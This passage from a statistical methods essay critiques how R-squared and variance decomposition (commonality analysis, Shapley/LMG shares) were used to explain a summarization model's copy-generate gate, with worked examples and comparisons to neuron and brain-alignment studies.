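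The rounding makes little difference. Wilber and colleagues also report that periods account for 22.1% of the sum of all $p_{gen}$ values, which implies that they make up 4.93% of tokens rather than 5%. Using 4.93%, the explained variance is 0.0262.

To express 0.0266 as a share of the variance of $p_{gen}$, we need the total variance, which the paper does not give. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the mean of the squares cannot exceed the mean $m$, and the variance cannot exceed $m-m^2$. For a mean of 0.204, this limit is 0.204 × 0.796, or about 0.162. Periods therefore explain at least 0.0266/0.162, or about 16%, of the variance. They explain at most 59%, because the period tag is one of the tags in the fit that reached 0.593. This means the total variance is at least 0.0266/0.593, or about 0.045.

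The true value probably lies well inside this range. A variance of 0.162 would require the gate to be exactly 0 or 1 at every token, with about 20% of tokens at 1. But at most about 5.4% of tokens can have a $p_{gen}$ above 0.95, since periods make up 92.1% of those tokens and only 5% of all tokens. A variance of 0.045 would require all tags other than the period to have the same mean gate value, which is hard to reconcile with the high coefficients for commas and colons and the negative ones for proper nouns.

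To settle the matter, someone would need to fit the tags again with all the periods left out. The result depends on the gate's total variance $V$. If $p_{gen}$ is nearly constant across periods, R-squared for the remaining tokens is

$$\frac{0.593V-0.0266}{V-0.0266}$$

The table shows the result for several possible values of $V$. Variation in the gate among the periods could raise the values in the last column, but by less than 0.04.

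| Total variance of $p_{gen}$ | Standard deviation | Share explained by periods alone | R-squared of tags without periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.21 | 59% | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.24 | 44% | 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 0.28 | 33% | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 27% | 0.45 |
| 0.162 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.51 |

Tags might therefore explain half the variance in the gate among words and other punctuation, or almost none of it. If the total variance were about 0.056, the refit would give an R-squared of 0.23, matching the published figure for XSum, where periods do not predict $p_{gen}$ significantly. Periods could then account for the entire gap between the two datasets.

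Wilber and colleagues do not report such a refit. Their Appendix C gives only the coefficients and R-squared values for XSum. But their code and the CNN/DailyMail model are public, so the refit should not be difficult.

The finding about periods still holds. Wilber and colleagues describe the cluster at the top of the range and infer from it that the generation distribution controls sentence-final punctuation entirely. But a rule that checks only whether the token is a period would capture this without any other grammatical information. The broader claim, that the switch varies with grammatical class, depends on the other tags, and 0.593 doesn't measure how well those tags predict the switch. There is precedent for leaving out unusual tokens, since Gurnee and colleagues excluded line breaks, padding and the marker that opens each text when they computed correlations between neurons in different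 models.

### The same slope, a different R-squared

For a regression with one numeric feature $x$, R-squared depends on three quantities:

$$R^2=\frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+\sigma^2}$$

Here $b$ is the slope, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the feature and $\sigma^2$ is the residual variance. Only the slope describes how the gate changes with the feature. The variance of the feature depends on which tokens are in the sample.

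Suppose a gate has values of 0.1 and 0.3 at two tokens with an edge distance of 2, and 0.2 and 0.4 at two tokens with an edge distance of 4. The average gate value rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the slope is 0.05 per edge. The explained sum of squares is 0.01 and the residual sum of squares is 0.04, which gives an R-squared of 0.2. In another text, the second pair of tokens has an edge distance of 6 and gate values of 0.3 and 0.5. The slope is still 0.05 and every residual is still 0.1 in size, but the explained sum of squares is now 0.04, so R-squared rises to 0.5.

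King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, describes two plots by the political scientist Christopher Achen with R-squared values of 0.2 and 0.5. The points lie equally close to the fitted line in both, but the feature varies more in the plot with the higher R-squared.

R-squared also depends on how often a tag occurs. Suppose a gate always averages 0.915 at periods and 0.167 elsewhere, with a residual variance of 0.03. If sentences are 20 tokens long, periods make up 5% of tokens and R-squared is 0.47. The same gate would have an R-squared of 0.63 on text with 10-token sentences and 0.27 on text with 50-token sentences.

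The R-squared values of 0.593 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.230 on XSum cannot be compared directly, because they are shares of two different variances. They come from two models that were trained on different data and wrote different summaries, with gates that average 0.204 and 0.828. On XSum the variance of the gate can be at most 0.828 × 0.172, or 0.142, so the tags explain at most 0.230 × 0.142, or 0.033, in absolute terms. On CNN/DailyMail they explain between 0.027 and 0.096. Tags therefore probably account for more variance in absolute terms on CNN/DailyMail, but the ranges overlap slightly, so this is not certain.

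The residual standard deviation, which is the square root of the residual variance, is easier to compare because it has the same units as the gate. For the tags on CNN/DailyMail it must lie between 0.14 and 0.26, which is large for a gate that averages 0.204. R-squared can make a fit look better than the residual standard deviation does. An R-squared of 0.593 means that the residual standard deviation is 36% smaller than the gate's own standard deviation, since the square root of 0.407 is 0.64. For an R-squared of 0.230 the reduction is 12%.

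A feature can also have a large effect and explain hardly any variance. Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, point out that if all workers had the same education, education would explain none of the variation in wages, even if an extra year of school would raise them a lot. They propose a "causal R-squared", which is the share of the variation in ordinary data that an effect measured in an experiment accounts for. Salt raises blood pressure by similar amounts in men and women, but by this measure it explains 7% of the variation among men and less than 1% among women. Similarly, a feature that is rare or nearly constant in the test summaries could have a large effect on a gate wherever it changes.

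### A straight line on a scale from 0 to 1

A linear model assumes that a feature has the same effect whatever the gate's starting value. King criticizes this assumption for yes/no outcomes such as whether a child goes to college, because it implies that an extra $1,000 of family income raises the chance of college by the same amount at every income. The money would make little difference to a family with an income of $1,000,000 or only $500, but a large difference to a family that can almost afford the fees.

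A gate has the same limits at 0 and 1. If each additional edge adds 0.5 to the score inside the sigmoid, one more edge raises the gate by about 0.12 from 0.5, but by only about 0.03 from 0.05. A linear model fits one slope to all of these cases, and that slope depends on how many tokens lie in each part of the range. So although King recommends coefficients over R-squared, the coefficients of a linear model for a gate also depend to some extent on the sample.

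A linear model can also predict impossible gate values. If the full CNN/DailyMail model predicts 0.1 for a token with the baseline tag, it predicts about −0.01 for a singular proper noun in the same position, and an even lower value if the noun is deeper in the tree.

The fit that uses tags alone has neither problem. Each prediction is an average of real gate values, so it must lie between 0 and 1, and each tag has its own coefficient, so the fit doesn't assume a straight line. The distances get one slope each, so their R-squared of 0.204 measures only the linear part of the relationship. If the gate rises steeply up to some edge distance and then levels off, the fit misses some of that pattern. Giving each value of edge distance its own coefficient, as with the tags, would make the comparison fairer.

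One way to respect the gate's limits is to predict its log-odds, $\log\frac{g}{1-g}$, instead of the gate itself. For the copy switch this is the score inside the sigmoid, so effects that add up inside the network also add up in the regression. But log-odds magnify tiny differences near 0 and 1. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes the log-odds by 2.3, about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.909. The first change makes almost no difference to the next word, while the second shifts two fifths of the weight from copying to generation. On CNN/DailyMail the cluster near 1.0 consists mostly of periods, so they could dominate a fit to the log-odds even more than a fit to the gate. If a value has been rounded to exactly 1, its log-odds are infinite.

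Fractional regression leaves the gate on its own scale and puts the sigmoid into the model, so that $\hat g_t=\sigma(b_0+b_1R_t+b_2E_t+\dots)$. It chooses the coefficients that maximize

$$\sum_t\left[g_t\log\hat g_t+(1-g_t)\log(1-\hat g_t)\right]$$

Logistic regression uses the same criterion for yes/no outcomes, but the formula also works for any value from 0 to 1, inclusive. The method makes an assumption about the average gate value for each combination of features, but not about how individual values scatter around that average.

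Beta regression usually uses the same curve for the average, but it also assumes that the values follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. If the average is $\mu$, the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+\phi)$, where a larger $\phi$ means less scatter. The variance therefore shrinks as the average nears 0 or 1, where a gate has less room to vary. The added assumption lets the model predict the whole distribution of gate values, not only the average. But the standard version cannot handle values of exactly 0 or 1, and a cluster at the top of the range may need a separate part of the model.

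The R-squared of a fit to the log-odds is a share of the variance in the log-odds, not in the gate values, so it should not be compared with 0.593. King argues that a straight line and a logistic curve should be compared by their fitted values, expressed as proportions. For gates, a researcher can likewise convert every model's predictions to the scale from 0 to 1 and compare the squared errors there. If the curve barely reduces the errors, the simpler linear model is good enough.

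For a router, the outcome may be binary, such as whether it picked a given expert. R-squared is often low for such outcomes even when the feature matters. Suppose half the tokens in a text are verbs and half are nouns, and an expert receives 30% of the verbs and 10% of the nouns. It receives 20% of all tokens, so the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The explained variance is 0.01, so R-squared is about 0.06, although verbs are three times as likely as nouns to go to this expert. No model that knows only the part of speech can achieve a higher R-squared on this text.

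### Explanation or prediction

In the 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued at length over whether R-squared was worth reporting at all. Achen wrote in 1982 that it "measures nothing of serious importance". *The R-Squared* (Lewis-Beck and Skalaban, 1991) quotes that remark and defends R-squared. According to a passage reproduced in the Harvard blog post *Fun with R2*, Achen would use R-squared only to describe the shape of the cloud of points. He recommended slopes to measure causal strength and the standard error of the regression to measure fit. That standard error is essentially the residual standard deviation, which is somewhere between 0.14 and 0.26 for the tags on CNN/DailyMail.

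King added that R-squared describes only the sample it was computed from and does not estimate any property of a wider population. He also suggested, sarcastically, that anyone who just wants a high R-squared could use predictors that closely resemble the outcome, or add and delete observations until the predictors vary more.

Both tricks can also occur innocently in work on gates. The summarizer's own entropies predict the switch best on XSum, but they come from the same computation as the switch, so their good fit doesn't mean the same thing as a good fit from grammatical features. Including or excluding periods changes which observations the model is fitted to, and could considerably change the result for the part-of-speech tags.

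King does allow one direct use for R-squared, comparing models with different features but the same outcome. Wilber and colleagues do this when they rank their four groups of features within one dataset, and the ranking fairly shows which group predicts best there. Their claim that part of speech does "a poorer job" on XSum is less well supported, because it compares models estimated on different data. Lewis-Beck and Skalaban quote a textbook in which Eric Hanushek and John Jackson urge extreme caution about such comparisons.

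The main argument for R-squared is that it measures prediction. Stratton and Thor accept that this would be enough if "explain" meant "predict", but their class-size example shows that the two can differ greatly. In data from a large American school experiment, class size predicts 8% of the variation in reading scores but causally explains only 3%. Most of its predictive power comes from other factors correlated with class size.

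King returned to the subject in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (1991), a reply to Robert Luskin, who had defended some uses of R-squared and related statistics. King agreed that Luskin had shown how to extract some useful information from them. He separated three reasons for choosing between statistical models: finding the true or full explanation, making predictions, and estimating particular causal effects. He thought political scientists appealed most often to the full explanation, which he considered the least useful aim, and should concentrate on causal effects. He considered prediction very useful but seldom what political scientists needed.

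Predicting a gate's decisions is sometimes enough. An engineer who wants to load the right expert into memory before a token arrives can use any feature that predicts the router's choice, even one that doesn't influence it. But Wilber and colleagues wanted to understand when and why a summarizer paraphrases, which requires more than a feature that predicts the gate.

### Many tokens, fewer summaries

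Every group of features reached $p<0.00001$. If the added features had true coefficients of zero and the test's assumptions held, an improvement this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. With so many tokens, even a very weak feature can pass the test. Passing also doesn't show that the relationship is linear, because a straight line can predict much better than no line even when the relationship isn't linear.

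The test also treats tokens from the same summary as independent. For example, the summary of the article about Raheem Sterling has the phrase "has managed just six goals this season" in two consecutive sentences. The second copy adds little information about how the gate relates to grammar, but the test counts each of its tokens as new evidence.

Statisticians call this clustering, and its effect depends on both the feature and the residuals. If every summary has $m$ tokens, the true variance of a coefficient is larger than the standard formula implies by a factor of roughly

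$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e$$

where $\rho_x$ is the correlation of the feature between two tokens of the same summary and $\rho_e$ is the same correlation for the residuals. With 500,000 tokens in 11,490 summaries, $m$ is about 44. If $\rho_x$ is 0.1 and $\rho_e$ is 0.2, the factor is 1.86, and the standard errors should be about 36% larger. Edge distance changes from word to word, so its $\rho_x$ is probably small. Clustering would do more damage to a feature that stays the same throughout a summary, such as the topic of the article.

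In the worst case, both correlations are 1 and each summary provides only as much information as a single token. CNN/DailyMail would still have 11,490 independent observations, enough for a single added feature to reach $p<0.00001$ if it raised R-squared by only about 0.0006. The main results would therefore almost certainly remain significant after a correction for clustering.

If R-squared is meant to measure how well the model predicts, the natural test uses tokens left out of the fit. To get a held-out R-squared, a researcher estimates the coefficients on one set of summaries, uses them to predict the gate in another set, and applies the usual formula to the errors there. The result can be negative if the predictions are worse than guessing the mean.

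If $k$ features are pure noise and there are $n$ independent tokens, an ordinary fit still reaches an R-squared of about $k/n$ on average, so the problem grows with the number of features. The usual English tag set has about 45 tags, so with 500,000 tokens, noise should add only about 0.0001. But a model with a separate indicator for each of 50,000 vocabulary words could reach about 0.10 from noise alone. The adjusted R-squared that Wilber and colleagues report corrects for this when tokens are independent. A held-out test does not rely on that assumption, provided that all the tokens from a summary go in the same set. If the researcher splits the tokens at random, one copy of "managed just six goals" may end up in the training set and the other in the test set, and the result will be too optimistic.

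Wilber and colleagues report neither a held-out R-squared nor a correction for clustering. This is a minor gap for a linear model with so few features. Tags would probably explain close to 59% of the gate's variance in new CNN/DailyMail summaries by the same summarizer, though other kinds of text would be a harder test. Periods cast more doubt on the result than overfitting does, and a held-out test would not remove that doubt, because the new summaries would have periods too.

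Resampling whole summaries would show how precise the figures are. The researcher draws 11,490 summaries with replacement from the original 11,490 and refits the model on all their tokens. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for R-squared, for each coefficient, or for the difference between two groups of features. The range is in the same units as the estimate, unlike a p-value, and it allows for the dependence between tokens within a summary.

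The method also shows whether a result depends on a few odd summaries. The XSum summary that repeats "binge - watch" supplies many nearly identical tokens. A resample either leaves out all of them or includes them all at least once, so a coefficient that depends heavily on summaries like this one will vary widely between resamples.

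## Dividing explained variance between part of speech and syntax

For the CNN/DailyMail summarizer, the separate R-squared values that Wilber and colleagues report for their four groups of features add up to 1.211, which is above the maximum possible R-squared of 1. The model with all four groups has an R-squared of only 0.648.

The sum is too high because the groups overlap. If a gate is high at full stops, a model with only tags can predict this, and a model with only distances can partly predict it too. Shared variance is variance that two or more groups could each account for alone. *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012) explains that the separate figures for correlated predictors generally add up to more than the joint R-squared because the sum includes shared variance more than once.

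A group's unique contribution is the drop in R-squared from removing that group from the full model. If the groups are uncorrelated, each one's unique contribution equals its separate R-squared, and there is no shared variance to divide. As correlations grow, the unique contributions usually shrink. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) warns that a ranking of features could change if it were possible to assign the shared variance to the right features.

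### What the published figures determine

Wilber and colleagues report no unique contributions, but their figures set some limits. The limits below are calculations from their table, not results from the paper. They rest on the fact that adding features to a least-squares fit never lowers its R-squared. (The penalty in adjusted R-squared is too small to matter here.)

Tags alone explain 0.593 and all four groups explain 0.648, so the other three groups together add 0.055 to the tags. None of them can add more than that by itself. The unique contribution of the two distances is therefore at most 0.055, and at least 0.149 of their 0.204, or 73%, is variance that the tags also account for. The same subtraction works for the two groups of entropies:

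| Group | R-squared alone | Unique contribution | Overlap with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer's own entropies | 0.274 | at most 0.055 | at least 0.219 |
| Language-model entropies | 0.140 | at most 0.055 | at least 0.085 |
| Edge and root distance | 0.204 | at most 0.055 | at least 0.149 |
| Part of speech | 0.593 | at most 0.374 | |

The limits on the unique contribution of part of speech are much looser. It equals 0.648 minus the joint R-squared of the other three groups, which the paper does not give. The summarizer's entropies alone explain 0.274, so the joint figure is at least that high and the tags' unique contribution is at most 0.374. If the three groups together explain no more than the sum of their separate figures, 0.618, the tags' unique contribution is at least 0.030. Removing the tags might therefore reduce the explained variance by more than half or hardly at all.

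Four groups can form 15 different models. Wilber and colleagues published R-squared for five of them, but they tested all combinations of nested models, so they must have fitted the other ten and had their R-squared values too.

On XSum, the summarizer's own entropies explain 0.476 of the variance and all four feature groups together explain 0.547, so the other three groups add 0.071. Part of speech explains 0.230 on its own, so at least 0.159 of that overlaps with the entropies. The distances explain only 0.049 on their own, which is less than 0.071, so their contribution could be entirely unique or entirely shared.

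Full stops may cause much of the overlap between tags and distances on CNN/DailyMail. By the earlier rough calculation, they account for at least 16% of the variance in the switch, more than the minimum overlap of 14.9%. Refitting without full stops could reduce both the overlap and the separate figures for tags and distances.

### Ways of dividing the credit

Take an invented gate and two features, an indicator for punctuation and the edge distance. The gate has a correlation of 0.7 with punctuation and 0.5 with edge distance, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Alone, punctuation explains 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance and edge distance explains 0.5² = 0.25. For two features, the joint R-squared is

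$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}=\frac{0.49+0.25-0.35}{0.75}=0.52$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the features' correlations with the gate and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. The separate figures add up to 0.74, so 0.22 must be shared.

One way to divide the 0.52 is by order of entry. If punctuation enters the model first, it gets 0.49 and edge distance gets the remaining 0.03. If edge distance enters first, it gets 0.25 and punctuation gets 0.27. The method measures how much a feature adds to what the model already contains. Because the result depends on the order, the method is useful when there is a good reason for that order. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether syntax matters beyond punctuation should enter punctuation first.

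A feature's unique contribution is the explained variance it adds when it enters the model last, which here is 0.27 for punctuation and 0.03 for edge distance. The model would lose that much explained variance without the feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, prefer measures of this kind because they are simple and have a clear meaning. But if two features are copies of each other, both have a unique contribution of zero, however well they predict the gate.

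Commonality analysis, which dates from the 1960s, reports the shared part separately instead of assigning it to anyone. For two features the shared part is

$$C=R_1^2+R_2^2-R_{12}^2=0.49+0.25-0.52=0.22$$

where $R_{12}^2$ is the joint R-squared. The full division is 0.27 unique to punctuation, 0.03 unique to edge distance and 0.22 shared. With $p$ features or groups there are $2^p-1$ parts, which means 7 for three groups and 15 for four. Nathans and colleagues recommend the method for finding out which predictors overlap and by how much, although they concede that parts shared among many predictors can be hard to interpret.

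A researcher who wants a single share for each feature can average over all orders of entry. Punctuation gets (0.49 + 0.27)/2 = 0.38 and edge distance gets (0.25 + 0.03)/2 = 0.14, which add up to 0.52. In general, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{S}\frac{\Delta_i(S)}{\binom{p-1}{|S|}}$$

where $\Delta_i(S)$ is the increase in R-squared when feature $i$ joins a model that already contains the features in $S$. The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other features, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of that size, so the formula averages the increases within each size of set and then averages over the $p$ sizes.

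*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) traces this method to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, and it is called LMG after their initials. Other researchers reinvented it as "hierarchical partitioning" and "dominance analysis". In 1992 John Stufken pointed out that it is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Its main attraction is that the shares are never negative and add up to the full R-squared. Acemoglu and colleagues extend it to models such as logistic regression, which suits a router's yes/no choices. They divide a measure of fit that is zero for a model without features and at most 1. Some software instead divides the raw log-likelihood, which generally isn't zero without features, so the shares don't add up to the full model's value.

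| Method | Punctuation | Edge distance | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.49 | 0.25 | | 0.74 |
| Punctuation first | 0.49 | 0.03 | | 0.52 |
| Edge distance first | 0.27 | 0.25 | | 0.52 |
| Commonality analysis | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Average over orders | 0.38 | 0.14 | | 0.52 |

The published figures for the copy switch also limit its Shapley shares. With four groups, a group's share gives a weight of 1/4 to the increase in R-squared when the group enters first, 1/4 to the increase when it enters last, and 1/12 to the increase over each of the six combinations in between. Setting every unpublished R-squared to its lowest or highest possible value gives part of speech a share between 0.245 and 0.452 on CNN/DailyMail. The distances get between 0.056 and 0.183, and the summarizer's own entropies get at most 0.212. Part of speech therefore has the largest Shapley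 share whatever the missing figures are, even though its unique contribution could be close to zero.

### When features explain more together

Sometimes two features together explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone, which statisticians call suppression. In the classical definition, a variable uncorrelated with the outcome still improves the fit when added to the model (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008, *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*).

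Suppose a gate responds to how large a boundary is compared with other boundaries in the same sentence, and long sentences have larger boundaries throughout. Edge distance has a correlation of 0.4 with the gate and 0.6 with sentence length, while sentence length has no correlation with the gate. Alone, edge distance explains 0.16 of the variance and sentence length explains none. Together they explain 0.16/(1 − 0.36) = 0.25, because the model can use sentence length to correct the edge distances. Commonality analysis gives a shared part of 0.16 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.09. The negative value is a useful sign of suppression, though it can't be read as an amount of overlap. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders of entry hides the suppression, because both results are positive, 0.205 for edge distance and 0.045 for sentence length.

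The summarizer's own entropies are a real example of suppression on CNN/DailyMail. Together they explain more variance in the switch than the sum of their squared correlations with it, so their shared part is negative, at about −0.04. A correlation of about 0.22 between the two entropies could produce this. On XSum, the squared correlations add up to 0.594 and the joint R-squared is 0.476, so the same two features have a positive shared part of about 0.12. Whether features overlap or suppress each other depends on the model and the text, as R-squared itself does.

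Suppression also affects how to read the limits on the copy switch, because the overlap of at least 0.149 between tags and distances is a net figure, with any suppression already subtracted.

### Why none of these methods identifies causes

Suppose a network has a gate that responds to commas. Commas have a correlation of 0.8 with the gate and 0.5 with boundary size, and boundary size has a correlation of 0.4 with the gate. The joint R-squared is 0.64, the same as for commas alone. In the joint model, the coefficient and unique contribution of boundary size are both zero, but averaging its contribution over both orders of adding the predictors gives it a share of 0.08.

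Two causal explanations fit these numbers. In the first, writers put commas at large boundaries, so boundaries affect the gate through commas. In the second, the parser measures a larger boundary wherever there is a comma, and the measured boundary has no effect on the gate. A zero share for boundaries would be correct only under the second explanation. Both explanations produce the same correlations, so no formula that uses only R-squared values can distinguish them.

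Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, makes this argument with two causal diagrams that imply the same regression. She therefore sees no reason to require a zero share for a feature with a zero coefficient when the question is causal. When features are correlated, averaging over their orders moves some credit from stronger to weaker ones, which she considers a sensible precaution when the causal structure is unknown.

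Verdinelli and Wasserman regard the same behavior as a defect, because a feature with no role in the true regression function can get a large Shapley value just by being correlated with features that do have a role. They also question why a measure of importance should depend on all the smaller models, most of which predict poorly. They recommend dividing a feature's unique contribution by the share of its variance that the other features cannot predict. For edge distance in the earlier example, this gives 0.03/0.75 = 0.04, the square of its standardized coefficient of 0.2. The division keeps the result from being small merely because the feature is correlated with others. But the result still describes the regression, and in the comma example it would be zero in both causal stories.

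Grömping also warns about using the shares to choose an intervention. An intervention can change the correlations between features as well as the feature it targets. For example, deleting the commas from a text would change both its tags and the trees a parser builds for it, so the original shares might not apply to the new text.

### Many tags and two distances

The comparison favors part of speech over syntax because the model can fit a separate average gate value for each tag, and so can match almost any pattern across word classes. Each of the two syntactic distances has a single slope, which can only match a gate that rises or falls steadily as the distance increases.

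For example, suppose that a gate is 0.8 at a root distance of 1 and 0.2 at root distances of 2, 3 and 4, with all four distances equally common. Root distance determines the gate completely, but a straight line in root distance explains only 60% of its variance. If the tokens at a root distance of 1 are exactly the full stops, the full-stop tag explains 100%. The tag then looks like the better explanation, although both features determine the gate completely.

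The limit of 0.055 on the distances' unique contribution therefore applies only to the two straight lines that Wilber and colleagues fitted. With a separate coefficient for each value of each distance, and perhaps for combinations of the two, syntax could add more than 0.055 to the variance explained by the tags. It could also account for more of the variance that the tags explain, which would lower the tags' unique contribution. The split between tags and syntax would then be different even though the summarizer was the same.

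None of the methods above corrects for this, including the average over orders. A recent study of the brain takes up the problem directly. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, predicted the brain activity of eight people who listened to stories in a scanner. Their predictors came from hidden states of the language model GPT-2 XL. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features, and sorted the features into five types. Some of their results for one layer are as follows:

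| Feature type | R-squared alone | Unique contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Prediction (tracks uncertainty about the next word) | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Lexical (tracks the form of a word) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The full model has an R-squared of 0.092. The unique contributions add up to 0.066, and Guo and colleagues report the remaining 0.026, or 28% of the explained variance, as shared. Semantic features rank first in every column, with 52% of the explained variance by unique contribution and 65% by Shapley value.

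The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Shapley values should add up to the full R-squared of 0.092, but these add up to 0.083, so 0.054 is 65% of their sum but only 59% of the full R-squared. Guo and colleagues estimated the values from 1,000 random orders, but sampling can't explain the gap, because the increases within any single order already add up to the full R-squared. The unique contributions of the four non-semantic types add up to 0.018, but adding all four to the semantic features raises R-squared by only 0.011. That requires either suppression or noise in the estimates, so the shared 0.026 is also a net figure.

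Semantic features make up 41% of the features in that layer and lexical features only 11%. Guo and colleagues argue that Shapley values are insensitive by construction to differences in group size. But a Shapley value is an average of increases in R-squared, and a larger group has more chances to produce them. Their comparison with random features is better evidence. Random selections of the same size as the semantic group reached a correlation of 0.198 with brain activity, while the semantic features reached 0.285. Squaring these figures gives 0.039 and 0.081, so group size alone could account for nearly half of the semantic R-squared.

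### Part of speech or particular words

A gate that responds to particular words will also vary with part of speech, because most words nearly always have the same tag. Some tags cover little more than a single token, so their coefficients are practically coefficients for that token. Wilber and colleagues list the eight tags with the largest coefficients on CNN/DailyMail, and five of them are for punctuation or symbols. The comma and the "#" sign each have their own tag, and the tag for sentence-final punctuation, which has the largest coefficient, covers little besides the full stop.

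Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, included word identity in an analysis of this kind. They trained LSTM translation models on United Nations documents and looked for neurons with close counterparts in separately trained models. For the highest-ranked neurons in an English–Spanish model, they computed how much of the variance in a neuron's activation disappears once the token's position in the sentence is known, and how much disappears once the token itself is known. Four of the neurons show how much the results varied:

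| Neuron | Explained by position | Explained by token identity |
|---|---|---|
| 464 | 92% | 10% |
| 260 | 0.71% | 94% |
| 124 | 77% | 48% |
| 394 | 0.38% | 22% |

Neuron 464 mostly tracks position, and neuron 260 tracks the token. For neuron 124, the variance explained by position and the variance explained by token identity add up to 125%, so they must overlap by at least 25 percentage points. Some overlap is natural, since full stops end sentences and certain words often start them. Bau and colleagues do not report how much variance position and token identity explain together, so the unique contribution of each is unknown. For neuron 394, at least 77% of the variance depends on something else or on position and token in combination.

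A part-of-speech analysis of neuron 260 would probably have found a fairly high R-squared, because tags group the same tokens into broader classes. It would not have shown that token identity explains 94% of the variance. That figure is somewhat inflated, though, because a word that occurs only once in the test set always matches its own average.

Another of their neurons, in an English–Arabic model, seemed to track tense. Its activations tended to be positive on present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". But it was also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "s" like many present-tense verbs. The model processes words as strings of characters, so it can detect such endings. Yet the neuron was also negative on the irregular past tense "held", which has no "-ed" ending. A tense label would predict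 this neuron's activations fairly well without showing how much they depend on spelling.

Bau and colleagues tested whether neurons matter by switching them off and measuring the damage to the translations, rather than by relying on explained variance. For three of their four ranking methods, switching off the top-ranked 10% of neurons lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 10%. In the English–Spanish model, changing the activation of a single neuron turned a past-tense translation into the present tense in up to 67% of cases.

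For the copy switch, a researcher could compare a model with one average per tag to a model with one average per word. If every word had only one tag, the word model would fit at least as well, and adding tags to it would change nothing even if part of speech mattered, because the word averages would already include its effect. The size of the gap between the models is more informative. If words with the same tag have similar gate values, the word model will do little better than the tag model. If it does much better on summaries left out of the fit, the gate varies with particular words or with something else that distinguishes them, such as how common they are. Wilber and colleagues did not include word identity among their features, so their 0.593 could reflect word classes, particular words or both.

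## What the gate could have responded to: timing, proxies and common causes

The copy switch gets its value before the summarizer writes a word. The regression predicts that value from the word's tag, identity and place in the parse tree, which are all facts about the word after it has been written. This is a reasonable way to describe a finished set of summaries, but it limits what the coefficients can mean.

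### One step of the decoder

Suppose that the summary so far is "Maria sold the old" and the next word will be "car". In the equations that See and colleagues give, the step runs in this order:

1. The decoder takes in the vector for the previous word, "old", and updates its hidden state, $s_t$.
2. It scores every token of the article against $s_t$ and turns the scores into attention weights.
3. It uses these weights to form the context vector, $h^*_t$.
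4. It computes the vocabulary distribution from $s_t$ and $h^*_t$, and $p_{gen}$ from $s_t$, $h^*_t$ and the vector for "old". Neither result is an input to the other.
5. It mixes the vocabulary and copy distributions in the proportion that $p_{gen}$ sets.
6. A search procedure uses the mixed distribution to choose "car".

The search procedure is beam search with a width of 4. It keeps the four most probable partial summaries, extends each by a word, and again keeps the best four. A candidate that contains "car" can therefore drop out several words later, and the data contain gate values only for the candidate that survived to the end.

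The tag and the two syntactic distances are determined even later, because Wilber and colleagues parsed finished summaries. A word's place in the tree can therefore depend on the words after it. In "Maria sold the old car.", the root distance of "Maria" is 2. In "Maria and her brother sold the old car.", it is 3, because the noun phrase "Maria" is now part of a larger noun phrase. If both sentences opened summaries of the same article, $p_{gen}$ at "Maria" would be the same, because nothing before that word differs. Tags can also depend on later words. In "The car sold at auction", the word "sold" is a past-tense verb if the sentence ends there and a past participle if it continues with "was red".

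Whether the gate could have responded to a feature depends on which words the feature is computed from, not on when the researcher computes it. Wilber and colleagues also ran their three outside language models over finished summaries, but the entropy of a next-word prediction depends only on the words before it. Of the feature groups that come from outside the summarizer, only these entropies use no information from after the gate's decision. They also explained the least variance on CNN/DailyMail, at 14%.

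### Which word the tag belongs to

Wilber and colleagues describe the part-of-speech feature in two ways. They first suggest that the model may base its decision on the category of "the most recently generated word", then say that the regression includes the tag of "the current word". When the decoder computes $p_{gen}$ in the example, the most recently generated word is the adjective "old", while the current word, if that means the word generated at that step, is the noun "car".

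Their results fit the second description. They recorded $p_{gen}$ "for each emitted token" and found that the vocabulary distribution has low entropy at full stops. If the values were shifted by one word, the values listed under a full stop would come from the step that starts the next sentence, where many words are usually possible. The low $p_{gen}$ values for names the model can produce only by copying also make more sense without a shift.

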